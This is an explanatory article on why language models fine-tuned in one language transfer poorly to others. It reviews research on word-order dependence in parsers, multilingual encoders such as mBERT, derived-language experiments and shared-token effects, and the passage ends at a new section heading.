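# Why language models trained in one language transfer poorly to others, and what this shows about generalisation under distribution shift

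## What does it mean to train a model in one language and use it in another?

Cross-lingual transfer means training a language model to do a task in one language and then using it for the same task in another. A company might train a model on English customer reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, and then run it on reviews in Turkish. People do this because marked examples are scarce. Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) write in *From Zero to Hero* that datasets of a useful size exist for only a handful of the world's 7,000 or more languages because annotation is expensive and tedious. Models usually do worse in the second language than in the first, which matters to anyone who does not write in English. The drop also interests researchers who study generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on inputs unlike the ones it learned from, because translating a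 sentence changes the input but keeps its meaning.

### The setting, step by step

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most English words are one token each, because models train so heavily on English. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. Tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings.

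Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens in an enormous body of raw text that nobody has to label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the correct prediction more likely. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples (inputs paired with correct answers).

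Researchers split the labelled examples into three sets, as the textbook's chapter *Logistic Regression* explains. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the development set, which the model does not train on, to choose between settings or between checkpoints, the copies of the model saved at different points in training. They use the test set only at the end, to score the model.

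Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer puts these pieces together as follows:

1. Pretrain a model on raw text in many languages.
2. Fine-tune it on labelled examples in one language, the source language, which is usually English.
3. Choose the checkpoint and settings that do best on a development set in the source language.
4. Run the model, without further training, on a test set in a target language, for which it has had no labelled examples of the task.

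Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in much this way in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) built *XTREME*, a widely used benchmark of nine tasks and 40 languages, around the same procedure. They did all their tuning on English data and urged others to do the same.

"Zero-shot" refers only to the labelled examples. A model that has never had a labelled French sentence may still have processed millions of raw ones in pretraining. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Word Reordering for Zero-shot Cross-lingual Structured Prediction*, work with a stricter version, in which the task model trains on no target-language text at all and relies on a ready-made set of word vectors that covers both languages. (In writing about chatbots, "zero-shot" has another sense: a prompt that contains instructions and no worked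 examples.)

There are two common ways to express how well a model transfers. Write E(M^S, T) for the score that a model fine-tuned in source language S gets on a test in target language T. The cross-lingual gap is the difference

E(M^S, S) − E(M^S, T),

the drop from source to target on the same content. Turc and colleagues prefer a ratio,

E(M^S, T) / E(M^T, T),

which compares the transferred model with one that had labelled data in the target language all along. The two can give quite different impressions. Suppose a model fine-tuned on English scores 80 in English and 60 in Swahili. The gap is 20 points, which looks bad. But if the same pretrained model reaches only 64 in Swahili after fine-tuning on Swahili, the ratio is 94 per cent, and most of the gap has little to do with the choice of English as the training language. Perhaps the model had too little Swahili text in pretraining,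 or the Swahili test is harder.

### Three kinds of model

The oldest evidence comes from task models that run on word embeddings. A researcher takes separate embeddings for English and French words and computes a mapping that brings both into a common space, so that French *chiot* lands close to English *puppy*. A model trained for some task on English sentences, with each word replaced by its vector, can then also run on French. Ahmad, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built parsers of this kind in *On Difficulties of Cross-Lingual Transfer with Order Differences*. They kept the embeddings frozen during training, since adjusting them further on English might have disturbed the match between the languages. These models are crude by present standards because a word has the same vector in every context. Their simplicity is useful to an experimenter because the parser starts with word vectors and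 grammatical tags that both languages share and learns everything else from English.

Multilingual encoders became the dominant approach from about 2019. An encoder turns a sentence into a series of vectors, one per token, each of which depends on the whole sentence. The best known are mBERT, trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, and XLM-R, trained on a much larger collection of web text in 100 languages. Both learned by predicting hidden tokens. To use one for a task, a researcher adds a small classifier on top and fine-tunes the model on labelled English examples. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) points out that the pretraining objective has no explicit cross-lingual term. It doesn't reward the model for representing the French *chiot* and the English *puppy* alike, so any correspondence is a by-product. Many researchers were therefore surprised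 that transfer worked at all.

Large language models, the systems most people now use, generate text token by token. After pretraining, they go through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good responses, and usually other stages. Jurafsky and Martin report that Google's Gemini covers 140 languages and Alibaba's Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects. English makes up far more of the training text than most other languages.

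The term "source language" is harder to apply to large language models. If a developer fine-tunes one on English solutions to mathematical problems, the source language for that training is English. But the model picked up most of its knowledge in pretraining, and the source language for a fact is whichever language the model learned it in. Outsiders often cannot find out which language that was. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that without access to the training data, it is hard to tell whether a large model has generalised or has met something similar before. Small, older models therefore provide clearer evidence about what causes poor transfer, though researchers still need to test large ones to learn how much the problem matters today.

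### The tasks

Seven tasks account for most of the evidence on cross-lingual transfer.

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither | "The shop is shut" contradicts "The shop is open" |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Give each word its grammatical class | *cute* is an adjective |
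| Named-entity recognition | Find the names of people, organisations and places | *Lagos* is a place |
| Question answering | Mark the words in a given paragraph that answer a question | The date of a battle, in a paragraph about the war |
| Dependency parsing | Link each word to the word it depends on, and label the relation | *cute* depends on *puppy* |
| Mathematical word problems | Work out a number from a short story | Two pizzas of 16 slices and two of 8 make 48 slices |
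| Closed-book fact recall | Answer a factual question with no text to consult | Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? |

Tagging and parsing concern a sentence's grammar, while inference and question answering depend more on its meaning. Lauscher and colleagues call the first group low-level tasks and the second high-level, and count named-entity recognition as low-level. There is no reason to expect the same obstacles in both groups.

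### Two kinds of overfitting

A model overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it does well on its training examples but badly on held-out examples of the same kind, because it has learned patterns that occur in the training set only by chance. If every training review that mentions Tuesday happens to be negative, for example, the model may learn to classify reviews containing "Tuesday" as negative. Researchers can detect the problem when the model scores lower on the development set than on the training set, and they respond by stopping training earlier or changing the settings.

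In source-language overfitting, the model relies on a regularity that holds throughout the source language but fails in other languages. This is harder to notice because the regularity also holds in the source-language development and test data. Ahmad and colleagues mean this when they write of overfitting "language-specific word order features".

Ji and colleagues give the example of a parser that learns from English phrases such as "A cute puppy", in which *cute* depends on *puppy*. *Dependency Parsing*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, labels this relation between an adjective and the noun it modifies AMOD. The parser must then handle the French equivalent, *un chiot mignon*, literally "a puppy cute". The common embedding space gives it a usable vector for every word, but it was never trained on an adjective that follows its noun.

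The parser could have learned at least two rules from English. One links an adjective to the noun it describes, whichever side that noun is on. The other links an adjective to the next noun on its right. The two rules nearly always give the same answer in English (exceptions such as "attorney general" are rare), so English data do little to favour one over the other during training. In French they can give different answers. In *un chiot mignon mange une pomme*, "a cute puppy eats an apple", the next noun to the right of *mignon* is *pomme*, so the second rule wrongly links "cute" to "apple". The same rule gets *un petit chiot*, "a small puppy", right, because French puts some common adjectives before the noun. A real parser weighs position along with many other cues instead of following one clean rule, so how often it makes this mistake depends on how much weight it gives position.

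Position is a surface feature, a property of a text's form rather than its meaning. Others include the script, the particular tokens and the function words (small grammatical words such as *the* and *of*). But these features often carry information about meaning. English uses word order to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so a parser is right to use position in English. Ji and colleagues therefore warn that a parser that discards word order altogether may do badly even in its source language.

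A similar problem occurs within English datasets. Hupkes and colleagues describe natural language inference datasets in which the answer is often "contradiction" when the second sentence contains a negation. A model that exploits this pattern can do well on held-out data from the same dataset and fail on a dataset constructed differently. Researchers can detect this shortcut by testing the model on a second English dataset, but that would not reveal reliance on the adjective rule, because ordinary English text of any kind follows it.

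### A change of input with the meaning held fixed

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which a model trained and the inputs it meets in use. Hupkes and colleagues set it out in terms of probability. If x is an input and y the correct answer, the data follow a joint distribution

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) describes which inputs occur and p(y | x) describes the task. An ordinary held-out test keeps both the same. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not: different inputs turn up, but the right answer to any given input is what it was.

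A change of language looks like covariate shift, except that French sentences hardly ever occur in English training data, so the labelled data contain no information about the correct answers for French inputs. It is more useful to describe the shift in terms of the input's meaning, m. The correct answer depends on m, so p(y | m) stays the same across languages, but p(x | m), the way a language puts a given meaning into words, changes. A model that recovered m perfectly and answered from it alone would have no cross-lingual gap. If a model relies partly on surface features, it will be right as long as those features keep the same relation to meaning as in training.

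This description does not suit every task. Hupkes and colleagues class some multilingual experiments as "full shift", where p(x) and p(y | x) both change. Next-word prediction is the obvious example, since the correct answers in French are French words. Parsing fits the description better, because the Universal Dependencies project annotates its languages under one scheme, so *mignon* gets the same link to *chiot* as *cute* gets to *puppy*. Even so, Lauscher and colleagues scored only the links, not their labels, on the grounds that differences in annotation between languages would confuse the comparison.

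Translation makes this kind of shift unusually easy to study because researchers can test a model on the same item in two languages. In a more typical shift, a model learns to classify book reviews and then has to classify reviews of kitchen equipment. The vocabulary changes, but so do the topics and complaints, and the new reviews may simply be harder to judge. XNLI, the standard test for natural language inference, consists of English sentence pairs and their professional translations into 14 other languages. XQuAD, a question-answering test, has 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions with answers, all translated from English into ten languages. If a model answers an item correctly in English but wrongly in Thai, it has failed on a question that is no harder in content. Lauscher and colleagues defend translated tests on this ground, arguing that scores on independently written tests would be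 hard to compare across languages.

Translated prose tends to use a narrower vocabulary than prose originally written in the language, and Hu and colleagues caution that even human translations may therefore understate how well a model transfers. A translator can also make a mistake or choose a phrase that changes the answer. Cultural differences remain after translation too, since a remark that reads as praise in one country may not in another.

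The tests for tagging, named entities and parsing in *XTREME* and similar collections mostly use different texts for each language, annotated separately, rather than translations. When a parser scores lower in French than in English on such data, part of the difference may come from the texts rather than the language. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the language can compare several models on the same French test set, or build the second language by altering one property of the first.

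## How does a model come to depend on the word order of its training language?

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether parsers depend on English word order by building four that differed in how much word order they could encode. They trained all four on the same English sentences and compared them on the same sentences from 30 target languages. If the parsers learn English order, those that encode word order most fully should do best in English and in languages with similar order, and should fall furthest behind in other languages.

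### A distance between word orders

Testing this requires a measure of how much two languages differ in word order. Each link in the Universal Dependencies data connects a modifier (*cute*) to its head (*puppy*), and the modifier comes either before or after the head. Ahmad and colleagues sorted the links into types by the grammatical class of the modifier, the class of the head and the label of the relation, and kept the 52 types that occur often enough in enough languages. For each language and type, they computed the share of links in which the modifier comes first. This gives each language a list of 52 numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two languages is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists (the Manhattan distance).

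The study's counts for Czech show how differences in word order produce a distance from English. Prepositions almost always come before their nouns in both languages, so they add nothing to the distance. An auxiliary verb comes before its main verb 99.6 per cent of the time in English and 83.7 per cent in Czech, a difference of 0.16. Nouns like *garden* in "eats in the garden" come before the verb 9.6 per cent of the time in English and 37.8 per cent in Czech, a difference of 0.28. On the study's scale, Norwegian is 0.06 from English, French 0.09, Czech 0.14, Hindi 0.40 and Japanese 0.49.

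Two languages can have similar word order overall but differ greatly in one construction. French is close to English overall, but in *Implicit Word Reordering with Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Dependency Parsing*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a pronoun object comes before its verb 91 per cent of the time in French and 14 per cent in English.

When Ahmad and colleagues grouped the languages by these lists alone, the groups nearly matched the language families. German and Dutch were the outliers, as both often put the object before the verb in subordinate clauses. The match supports the measure, but it also means that a language far from English in word order is usually unrelated to English, and so differs from it in many other ways.

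### What a parser can register about position

The study compares four parsers, made by pairing each of two encoders with each of two decoders. All four start from the same frozen embeddings and grammatical tags. The encoder turns each word's vector into one that reflects the surrounding sentence, and the decoder uses these vectors to choose a head for every word.

The recurrent encoder processes the sentence one word at a time, once from each end, and updates a running summary after each word. The summary after "a cute" differs from the summary after "cute a", so word order affects everything the encoder produces.

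The self-attention encoder lets each word draw on all the others at once. How much word i draws on word j depends on a score,

e_ij = q_i · (k_j + a_ij) / √d,

where q_i and k_j are vectors computed from the two words, d is their length, and a_ij is a learned vector for the position of j relative to i. (A similar position vector enters the mixture that the word receives.) Without a_ij, the score would depend on the two words alone and the encoder would treat a shuffled sentence exactly like the original. In the usual design, a_ij depends on the offset j − i, cut off at some maximum k in either direction. With k = 10 there are 21 position vectors, ten for words on the left, ten for words on the right and one for the word itself. Ahmad and colleagues made a_ij depend instead on

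min(|j − i|, k),

which leaves 11 vectors. Two words at equal distances on opposite sides now get the same one. The encoder can register that a word is near but not which side it is on.

Take *un chiot mignon mange une pomme* ("a cute puppy eats an apple") again, as the encoder processes *mignon*:

| | un | chiot | mignon | mange | une | pomme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset with its sign | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
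| Offset without its sign | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A model can link an adjective to the next noun on its right by giving high scores to nouns at positive offsets, such as +1 in "cute puppy" and +2 in "cute little puppy". An encoder that uses the sign of the offset can learn this rule from English, and may then favour *pomme*, at +3, over *chiot*, at −1. Without the sign, *chiot* gets the same position vector as "puppy" in "cute puppy", and it is the nearer of the two nouns.

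In exchange, the encoder can no longer use position to distinguish two words that are equally far from a third. *Mange* is also one word away from *mignon*, and in English both "a" and "puppy" are one word away from "cute". The parser has to tell such words apart by their meaning and grammatical class, which carry over to French.

The decoders also differ in their sensitivity to word order. The graph-based decoder scores every pair of words from their vectors and picks the best tree, without using the words' order. The stack-pointer decoder builds the tree from the top down, one link at a time, and tracks its steps with a recurrent network, which makes it sensitive to order. The paper calls the self-attention encoder and the graph-based decoder "order-free", though "direction-free" describes the encoder better, since it still uses the distance between words.

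### What happened in the 30 languages

The scores below are unlabelled attachment scores, the percentage of words that a parser links to the right head. The last column gives the scores of a parser trained on the target language.

| Language | Distance from English | Recurrent encoder, stack-pointer decoder | Direction-free encoder, graph-based decoder | Trained on the target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
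| English | 0.00 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Norwegian | 0.06 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 94.5 |
| French | 0.09 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 91.9 |
| German | 0.14 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 88.6 |
| Arabic | 0.26 | 32.9 | 38.1 | 86.2 |
| Hindi | 0.40 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 95.6 |
| Japanese | 0.49 | 15.2 | 28.2 | 89.1 |

The fully order-sensitive parser is slightly better in English and Norwegian, about ten points worse in Hindi and thirteen points worse in Japanese. The apparent exception in French comes from the decoder, since the recurrent encoder with the graph-based decoder scores 78.4 there, the best of the four parsers.

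Averaged over all the languages, the direction-free parser scores 64.1 and the other three score between 62.2 and 62.7. The advantage is small, partly because most of the languages are European and their word order is close to that of English, so direction helps as much as it hurts.

A recurrent network and a self-attention encoder differ in more than their access to direction, so the table alone doesn't show which difference matters. Ahmad and colleagues also ran the self-attention encoder with the sign put back and nothing else changed. The average fell from 64.6 to 63.9 (they scored this comparison on a larger set of sentences, so the baseline differs slightly from the table's). Restoring the sign improved results on languages close to English but generally worsened them on distant ones. This is the best evidence in the study that encoding direction itself harms transfer, although the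 average effect is only 0.7 points.

### Modifiers on the less familiar side

The parsers also make more errors on word orders that are less common in English. Accuracy reaches about 80 when a modifier comes immediately before its head, but only around 40 when it comes immediately after. In English, the modifier comes first in about 80 per cent of links between adjacent words, compared with 68 per cent in the average language of the study. The parsers therefore trained on few examples of modifiers immediately after their heads, an order that other languages use more.

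Some of this difference might come from the relations themselves, since the kinds of modifier that follow their heads could be harder to parse in any language. The Czech results help test this because Czech word order is flexible and the same relation occurs in both directions. The direction-free parser finds the right head for 88.9 per cent of Czech adjectives that precede their noun and for 41.8 per cent of those that follow it.

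Subjects and objects fail in a more revealing way. These are the direction-free parser's scores in Czech:

| | Right head (%) | Right head and right label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object after the verb, as in English | 73.2 | 65.2 |
| Object before the verb | 55.6 | 0.6 |
| Subject before the verb, as in English | 61.4 | 58.3 |
| Subject after the verb | 64.1 | 3.8 |

When a Czech subject follows its verb, the English-trained parser links it to the right verb as often as it does other subjects, but almost never labels it a subject. This is what one would expect if the parser had learned from English to label the noun before the verb as the subject and the noun after it as the object. Czech marks these roles largely with case endings, which English nouns don't have, so training on English didn't teach the parser to use them.

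This mistake is surprising in a parser that sees only unsigned distances between words, but Ahmad and colleagues suggest that these distances still leak some information about position. A word at the edge of a sentence has a different set of distances to the other words than a word in the middle, so the parser can still learn to prefer a verb in the middle, as in English. Punctuation could supply the rest of the information, since the full stop is usually closer to an English object than to the subject. A model may therefore be able to reconstruct a cue that has been removed by using the cues that remain.

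### How much of the loss is due to order?

For each of the four parsers, the correlation between a language's order distance from English and the drop in score from English is around 0.9. The pattern also holds when the parser is trained on other languages. Ahmad and colleagues trained a parser on 4,000 sentences of each language in turn and tested it on all the others. Languages with a larger average distance from the rest did worse both as sources (a correlation of −0.90) and as targets (−0.87).

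The correlation of 0.9 is just as high for the parser that cannot register direction, so it can't be read as the share of the problem that word order causes. Languages with unfamiliar word order also tend to differ from English in vocabulary and grammar, and to have word embeddings that match the English ones less well. For Chinese and Japanese the match was so poor that the researchers removed the words and ran the parsers on grammatical classes alone, which improved the scores. The Japanese figures in the table therefore come from parsers that had no access to the words.

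In Hindi, the order-sensitive parser scores 70 points below one trained on Hindi, and the direction-free design recovers only about ten of those points. Removing position information altogether makes transfer worse. A self-attention encoder without it averages 28.2 across the languages, less than half the score of the direction-free version, probably because it cannot represent which words are near each other, information that is useful in every language in the study. Direction is useful only where the target language's word order agrees with the source's.

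The order of verb and object, the usual textbook example of a word-order difference, fits the account less well than one might expect. For that relation alone, the correlation between the difference in order and the difference in performance is 0.64. Noun objects make up only about 3 per cent of words, and they can be far from their verbs. Most of the links a parser has to get right are of other kinds, such as those between nouns and their prepositions, adjectives and articles.

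Grammatical links can also change between languages in ways other than word order. A translator may turn a verb into a noun, or an object into a prepositional phrase. *On the Relation between Syntactic Divergence and Zero-Shot Performance* (2021) examines individual links in English sentences and their translations, and reports a strong relation between how stable a link is in translation and how well a parser trained on English recovers it.

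### Does pretraining on many languages remove the dependence?

Multilingual encoders such as mBERT can still come to depend on English word order, even though they can hardly predict hidden Japanese words well without learning something about Japanese word order. Fine-tuning uses only English sentences, and mBERT adds a learned vector for each absolute position in the sentence to the token's embedding, so the new task layer has full access to English word order while it learns.

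Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned mBERT to tag parts of speech and tested it across 41 languages. A model fine-tuned on English tags Bulgarian with 87.1 per cent accuracy and Japanese with 49.4 per cent. Neither language uses the Latin alphabet, so script alone cannot explain the difference. Bulgarian has the same subject-verb-object order as English, but Japanese has subject-object-verb order. The paper concludes that mBERT can map the structures it has learned onto a new vocabulary, but "does not seem to learn systematic transformations of those structures" to suit a different word order.

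Their averages over groups of languages support this only in part:

| Order of the fine-tuning language | Accuracy on other SVO languages (%) | Accuracy on other SOV languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVO | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| SOV | 64.0 | 64.2 |

The top row appears to show a clear effect of word order, but the bottom row shows almost none. A model fine-tuned on one SOV language does no better on another SOV language than on an SVO one. The choice of languages probably explains this. The SVO group is mostly European, whereas the SOV group includes Basque, Japanese, Tamil and Turkish, which have little in common beyond their word order. The results for adjective and noun order are also mixed. On languages that put the adjective first, models fine-tuned on languages with the opposite order do slightly better (75.1) than models fine-tuned on languages with the same order (73.3).

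More recent work on language models also suggests that word order is confounded with resources. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) found no difference between SVO and SOV languages in models trained on 5 megabytes of text, but a large advantage for SVO at 1 gigabyte. The advantage correlated with a language's resource level and data quality rather than with its word order.

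Parsing gives stronger evidence. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) compared mBERT with the direction-free parser on the same 31 languages. Without any annotated grammatical classes, mBERT's accuracy at finding the right head was 7.3 points higher on average, reaching 49.8 per cent in Hindi and 36.6 per cent in Japanese. So a model with full access to word order can beat one without it, if its representations of words are good enough. Some of the largest gains came in languages whose word order was never the main obstacle, such as Croatian, which rose from 61.9 to 80.7 per cent. But the score that also requires the right label improved by only 0.4 points on average, and in Japanese it fell. Most of the gap in Hindi and Japanese also remained, since mBERT fine-tuned on either language itself finds the right head about 94 or 95 per cent of the time.

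Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an mBERT parser on newer versions of the same treebanks, with a correlation of −0.88 between order distance and performance. Their parser scored 25.2 in Japanese, below the 28.2 that the direction-free parser had scored on older data without pretraining on Japanese sentences. Lowphansirikul, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping*, still call zero-shot parsing a significant challenge for such encoders. They moved the objects of English sentences in front of their verbs and found that mBERT's internal representations shifted, much as they do after a mild random shuffle of the words.

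These correlations compare scores on different test sets, some of which are harder than others. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, avoided this problem by using each test set to compare models trained on different source languages. They tested parsers and taggers from 70 source languages on 153 target languages. Grammatical similarity, which covers word order and other features, was the best predictor of parsing performance. The average correlation was 0.57, or 0.69 for targets in mBERT's pretraining data. The 0.57 is well below the earlier 0.9, but it comes from a stricter test. The amount of labelled training data hardly mattered.

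The effect weakens as tasks depend less on grammar. For tagging, Blaschke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37. A single overall similarity score may understate the effect. *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021) found that separate grammatical features predicted zero-shot scores two to four times better than one aggregate distance, and that word order was the crucial feature for tagging. For sorting sentences by topic with mBERT representations, no measure of similarity predicted much, and it mattered more whether the languages, especially the target, had been part of pretraining.

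Natural language inference falls somewhere in between. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.46 between a language's similarity to English in word order and mBERT's zero-shot accuracy on XNLI, but with only 14 target languages this is suggestive at best. In reading comprehension, *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2019) found that rearranging the English training text into Korean order barely changed the results in Korean. The effect of word order can also differ between tasks within one system. In *Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding for English-Hindi*, Gaspers and Do moved the verbs in a voice assistant's English training commands to the end, as in Hindi. The model became much better at picking out details such as an artist's name, but hardly better at recognising what the user wanted done.

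There is much less evidence about large language models. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models the grammar of an artificial language in the prompt and asked for translations into it. The target language's word order, whether SVO, SOV or the very rare OVS (object, verb, subject), made a negligible difference. A model that can follow an explicit description of an unfamiliar order is not tied to English order in the way that the 2019 parsers were. But a model fine-tuned on English examples gets no such description, and has to work out from English alone which regularities belong to the task.

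## Which differences between languages hurt transfer when each is varied alone?

Japanese differs from English in script, vocabulary and word order, and the Japanese Wikipedia contains different articles from the English one. A researcher who compares natural languages cannot change one of these and hold the rest fixed.

Comparing more languages only partly helps to isolate the effect of a single difference, because grammatical features tend to occur together. Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, measured how differently mBERT represents the same grammatical relations in 24 languages. This measure correlated at 0.76 with the drop in parsing score between two languages. They then predicted the measure from 116 grammatical features, and the order of nouns and relative clauses contributed most to the prediction. But languages that put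 the object before the verb, for example, also tend to put words like *in* after the noun. A feature may therefore seem important only because it occurs alongside the one that has the effect, which may not be among the 116.

### Building a language that differs in one respect

Researchers can instead construct the second language by changing one property of a natural language in every sentence of a large body of text. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) points out that an artificial language made this way, called a derived language, keeps the complexity and irregularity of real text.

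Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, ran the broadest set of transfer experiments of this kind. They started from English, French, Hindi and Arabic and applied four changes to each:

| Change | What happens to each sentence | "Anna reads long books" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | The tokens appear in reverse | "books long reads Anna" |
| Random order | The tokens appear in a new random order each time | "long Anna books reads" |
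| New script | A new token replaces each old one | Four unfamiliar tokens in the same order |
| Another language's syntax | The words around nouns and verbs move to follow another language's order | "Anna reads books long" (French order) |

English took on French order, and the other three languages took on English order. For each of the 16 pairs, the researchers did the following:

1. Pretrain a small encoder on 500 megabytes of Wikipedia in the original language together with the derived version.
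2. Fine-tune it on labelled examples in the original language.
3. Apply the same change to the development set, moving any word-level labels along with their words, and score the model on the result.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the encoder on labelled examples in the derived language and score it on the same set.

With O for the original language and D for the derived one, the measure of transfer is

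E(M^O, D) − E(M^D, D),

the zero-shot score minus the supervised score. The researchers also fine-tuned a model that had pretrained on the original language alone, to find out how much pretraining on the derived language contributes.

### One change at a time

These are the average differences, in points, over the four original languages:

| Change | Inference | Entity recognition | Tagging | Question answering |
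|---|---|---|---|---|
| New script | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 | about 0 |
| Another language's syntax | −0.9 | −14.6 | −4.4 | – |
| Random order | −3.6 | −26.3 | −11.2 | – |
| Inversion | −10.2 | −49.1 | −30.2 | −32.8 |

(Two cells are empty because reordering can scatter the words of an answer across the paragraph.)

Changing only the script barely hurts transfer if the model was pretrained on text in the new script. Without that pretraining, scores fall by 37 points on inference and 83 on entity recognition. Pires and colleagues had found the same limit in natural languages, where a BERT pretrained only on English scored near zero at recognising names in other scripts.

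Inversion does far more damage, and pretraining on inverted text hardly helps. The loss on entity recognition is 49 points with that pretraining and 47 without it. Random order destroys more information than inversion but hurts less, perhaps because it leaves about half of all word pairs in their usual sequence. Inversion reverses every pair, so if a model has learned from the original language that one kind of word precedes another, that rule is wrong every time.

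The effects vary widely between languages. Inversion lowers tagging scores by 0.7 points in English and 74.5 in Hindi, so the average drop of 30 points is a poor guide to the drop in a fifth language.

The new-script result also depends on a favourable choice of text. In the main experiment, the derived text contains the same sentences as the original, as if someone had translated all the pretraining data. Deshpande and colleagues repeated the experiment with different sentences for the two languages. When both sets came from Wikipedia, the average loss on entity recognition rose from 1.9 to 4.9 points. When the derived language's text came from general web pages instead, the loss rose to 22.0 points. The corresponding losses on inference were smaller, at 1.0, 1.8 and 5.9 points. The web text available in Swahili also covers different subjects from the text available in English, so some of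 the transfer loss that seems to come from differences between the languages may come from differences in what their texts cover.

### Script and order together

Natural languages that differ in script usually differ in other ways too, so Deshpande and colleagues combined the new script with each change of order. They did this only for English, so the figures below are not comparable with the four-language averages above.

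| Change to English | Inference | Entity recognition | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| New script | −2.1 | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| French syntax | −1.8 | −7.8 | −0.9 |
| French syntax and new script | −5.7 | −14.2 | −2.0 |
| Random order | −5.0 | −28.5 | −11.9 |
| Random order and new script | −27.7 | −46.3 | −59.0 |
| Inversion | −3.4 | −44.5 | −0.7 |
| Inversion and new script | −19.2 | −51.5 | −42.7 |

The combined loss is usually much larger than the sum of the separate ones. On tagging, inversion and a new script lower the score by a total of about 1 point when applied separately, but by 43 points when applied together. A likely explanation is that the model can match corresponding words in two ways. If the languages share tokens, the match is direct. If they share word order, each new token appears in the same contexts as its counterpart, and the model can use those contexts to match them. Either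 way is enough on its own, but inversion with a new script removes both.

The largest losses come from word orders that no natural language has. French syntax is the only realistic change in the table, and it reduces transfer only modestly, even when combined with a new script. But French word order is already close to that of English. Deshpande and colleagues did not test English with Japanese word order, which would have been harder and more informative.

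The interaction helps explain an apparent disagreement over shared vocabulary. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a "Fake-English" by replacing every English character with one that no other language uses. They pretrained each encoder on Fake-English and one natural language, fine-tuned it on Fake-English, and compared it with an encoder that used ordinary English. Using Fake-English lowered accuracy on natural language inference from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian and from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi. They concluded that shared word pieces play a negligible role in transfer.

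Russian and Hindi use different scripts from English, so they shared few word pieces with it and had little overlap to lose. Spanish had more to lose, but its word order is similar to that of English, and from the results of Deshpande and colleagues we would expect a small effect in that case. Hindi differs from English in both word order and script, and it has the lowest score. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) likewise reports that transfer works without any shared tokens, but that sharing more tokens helps, especially between less closely related languages.

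*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) rewrote the text of seven natural languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, in the Latin alphabet without changing their word order, and trained new models on it. It tested whether a sentence in one language made the model favour a similar structure in English. The shared script strengthened this influence, and the helpful effects grew more than the harmful ones.

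### A conflict over shared tokens

A newer experiment is harder to reconcile with Fake-English. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained each model on English and one of six other languages. The models predicted the next token, as chatbots do, but were only about the size of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The researchers controlled which tokens the two languages shared by giving every other token a separate vocabulary entry, and so a separate embedding, for each language. This did not change how words were split into tokens.

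When the languages shared no tokens, transfer almost disappeared. Accuracy on natural language inference fell from 74.6 to 42.7 per cent in Spanish, from 69.4 to 35.0 in German and from 63.3 to 36.4 in Chinese. Guessing gives 33.3. English accuracy barely changed. Another experiment also removed all shared vocabulary between English and Spanish, but its Spanish accuracy on the same task was 70.9 per cent.

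One possible reason the results differ is the training objective. The encoders in the Fake-English experiment could use the words on both sides of a hidden token, which may make it easier to match words by context. The two experiments also used different pretraining text and training procedures, and Kallini and colleagues suggest that longer training or a different model size might change their result. Until someone tests these factors separately, the safest conclusion is that transfer without shared tokens is possible but not guaranteed. Kallini and colleagues' result is more relevant to current chatbots because their models are of the same general kind.

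Transfer also depends on which tokens the languages share. Kallini and colleagues ranked the shared tokens by how similar their meanings were in the two languages and kept either the more similar half or the less similar half. In Spanish and German the choice made little difference. In Arabic, accuracy was 61.1 with the similar half and 49.4 with the dissimilar half, even though the dissimilar tokens make up much more of the text. Even sharing false friends (words with the same form but different meanings) was better than sharing no tokens.

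### Which part of word order matters

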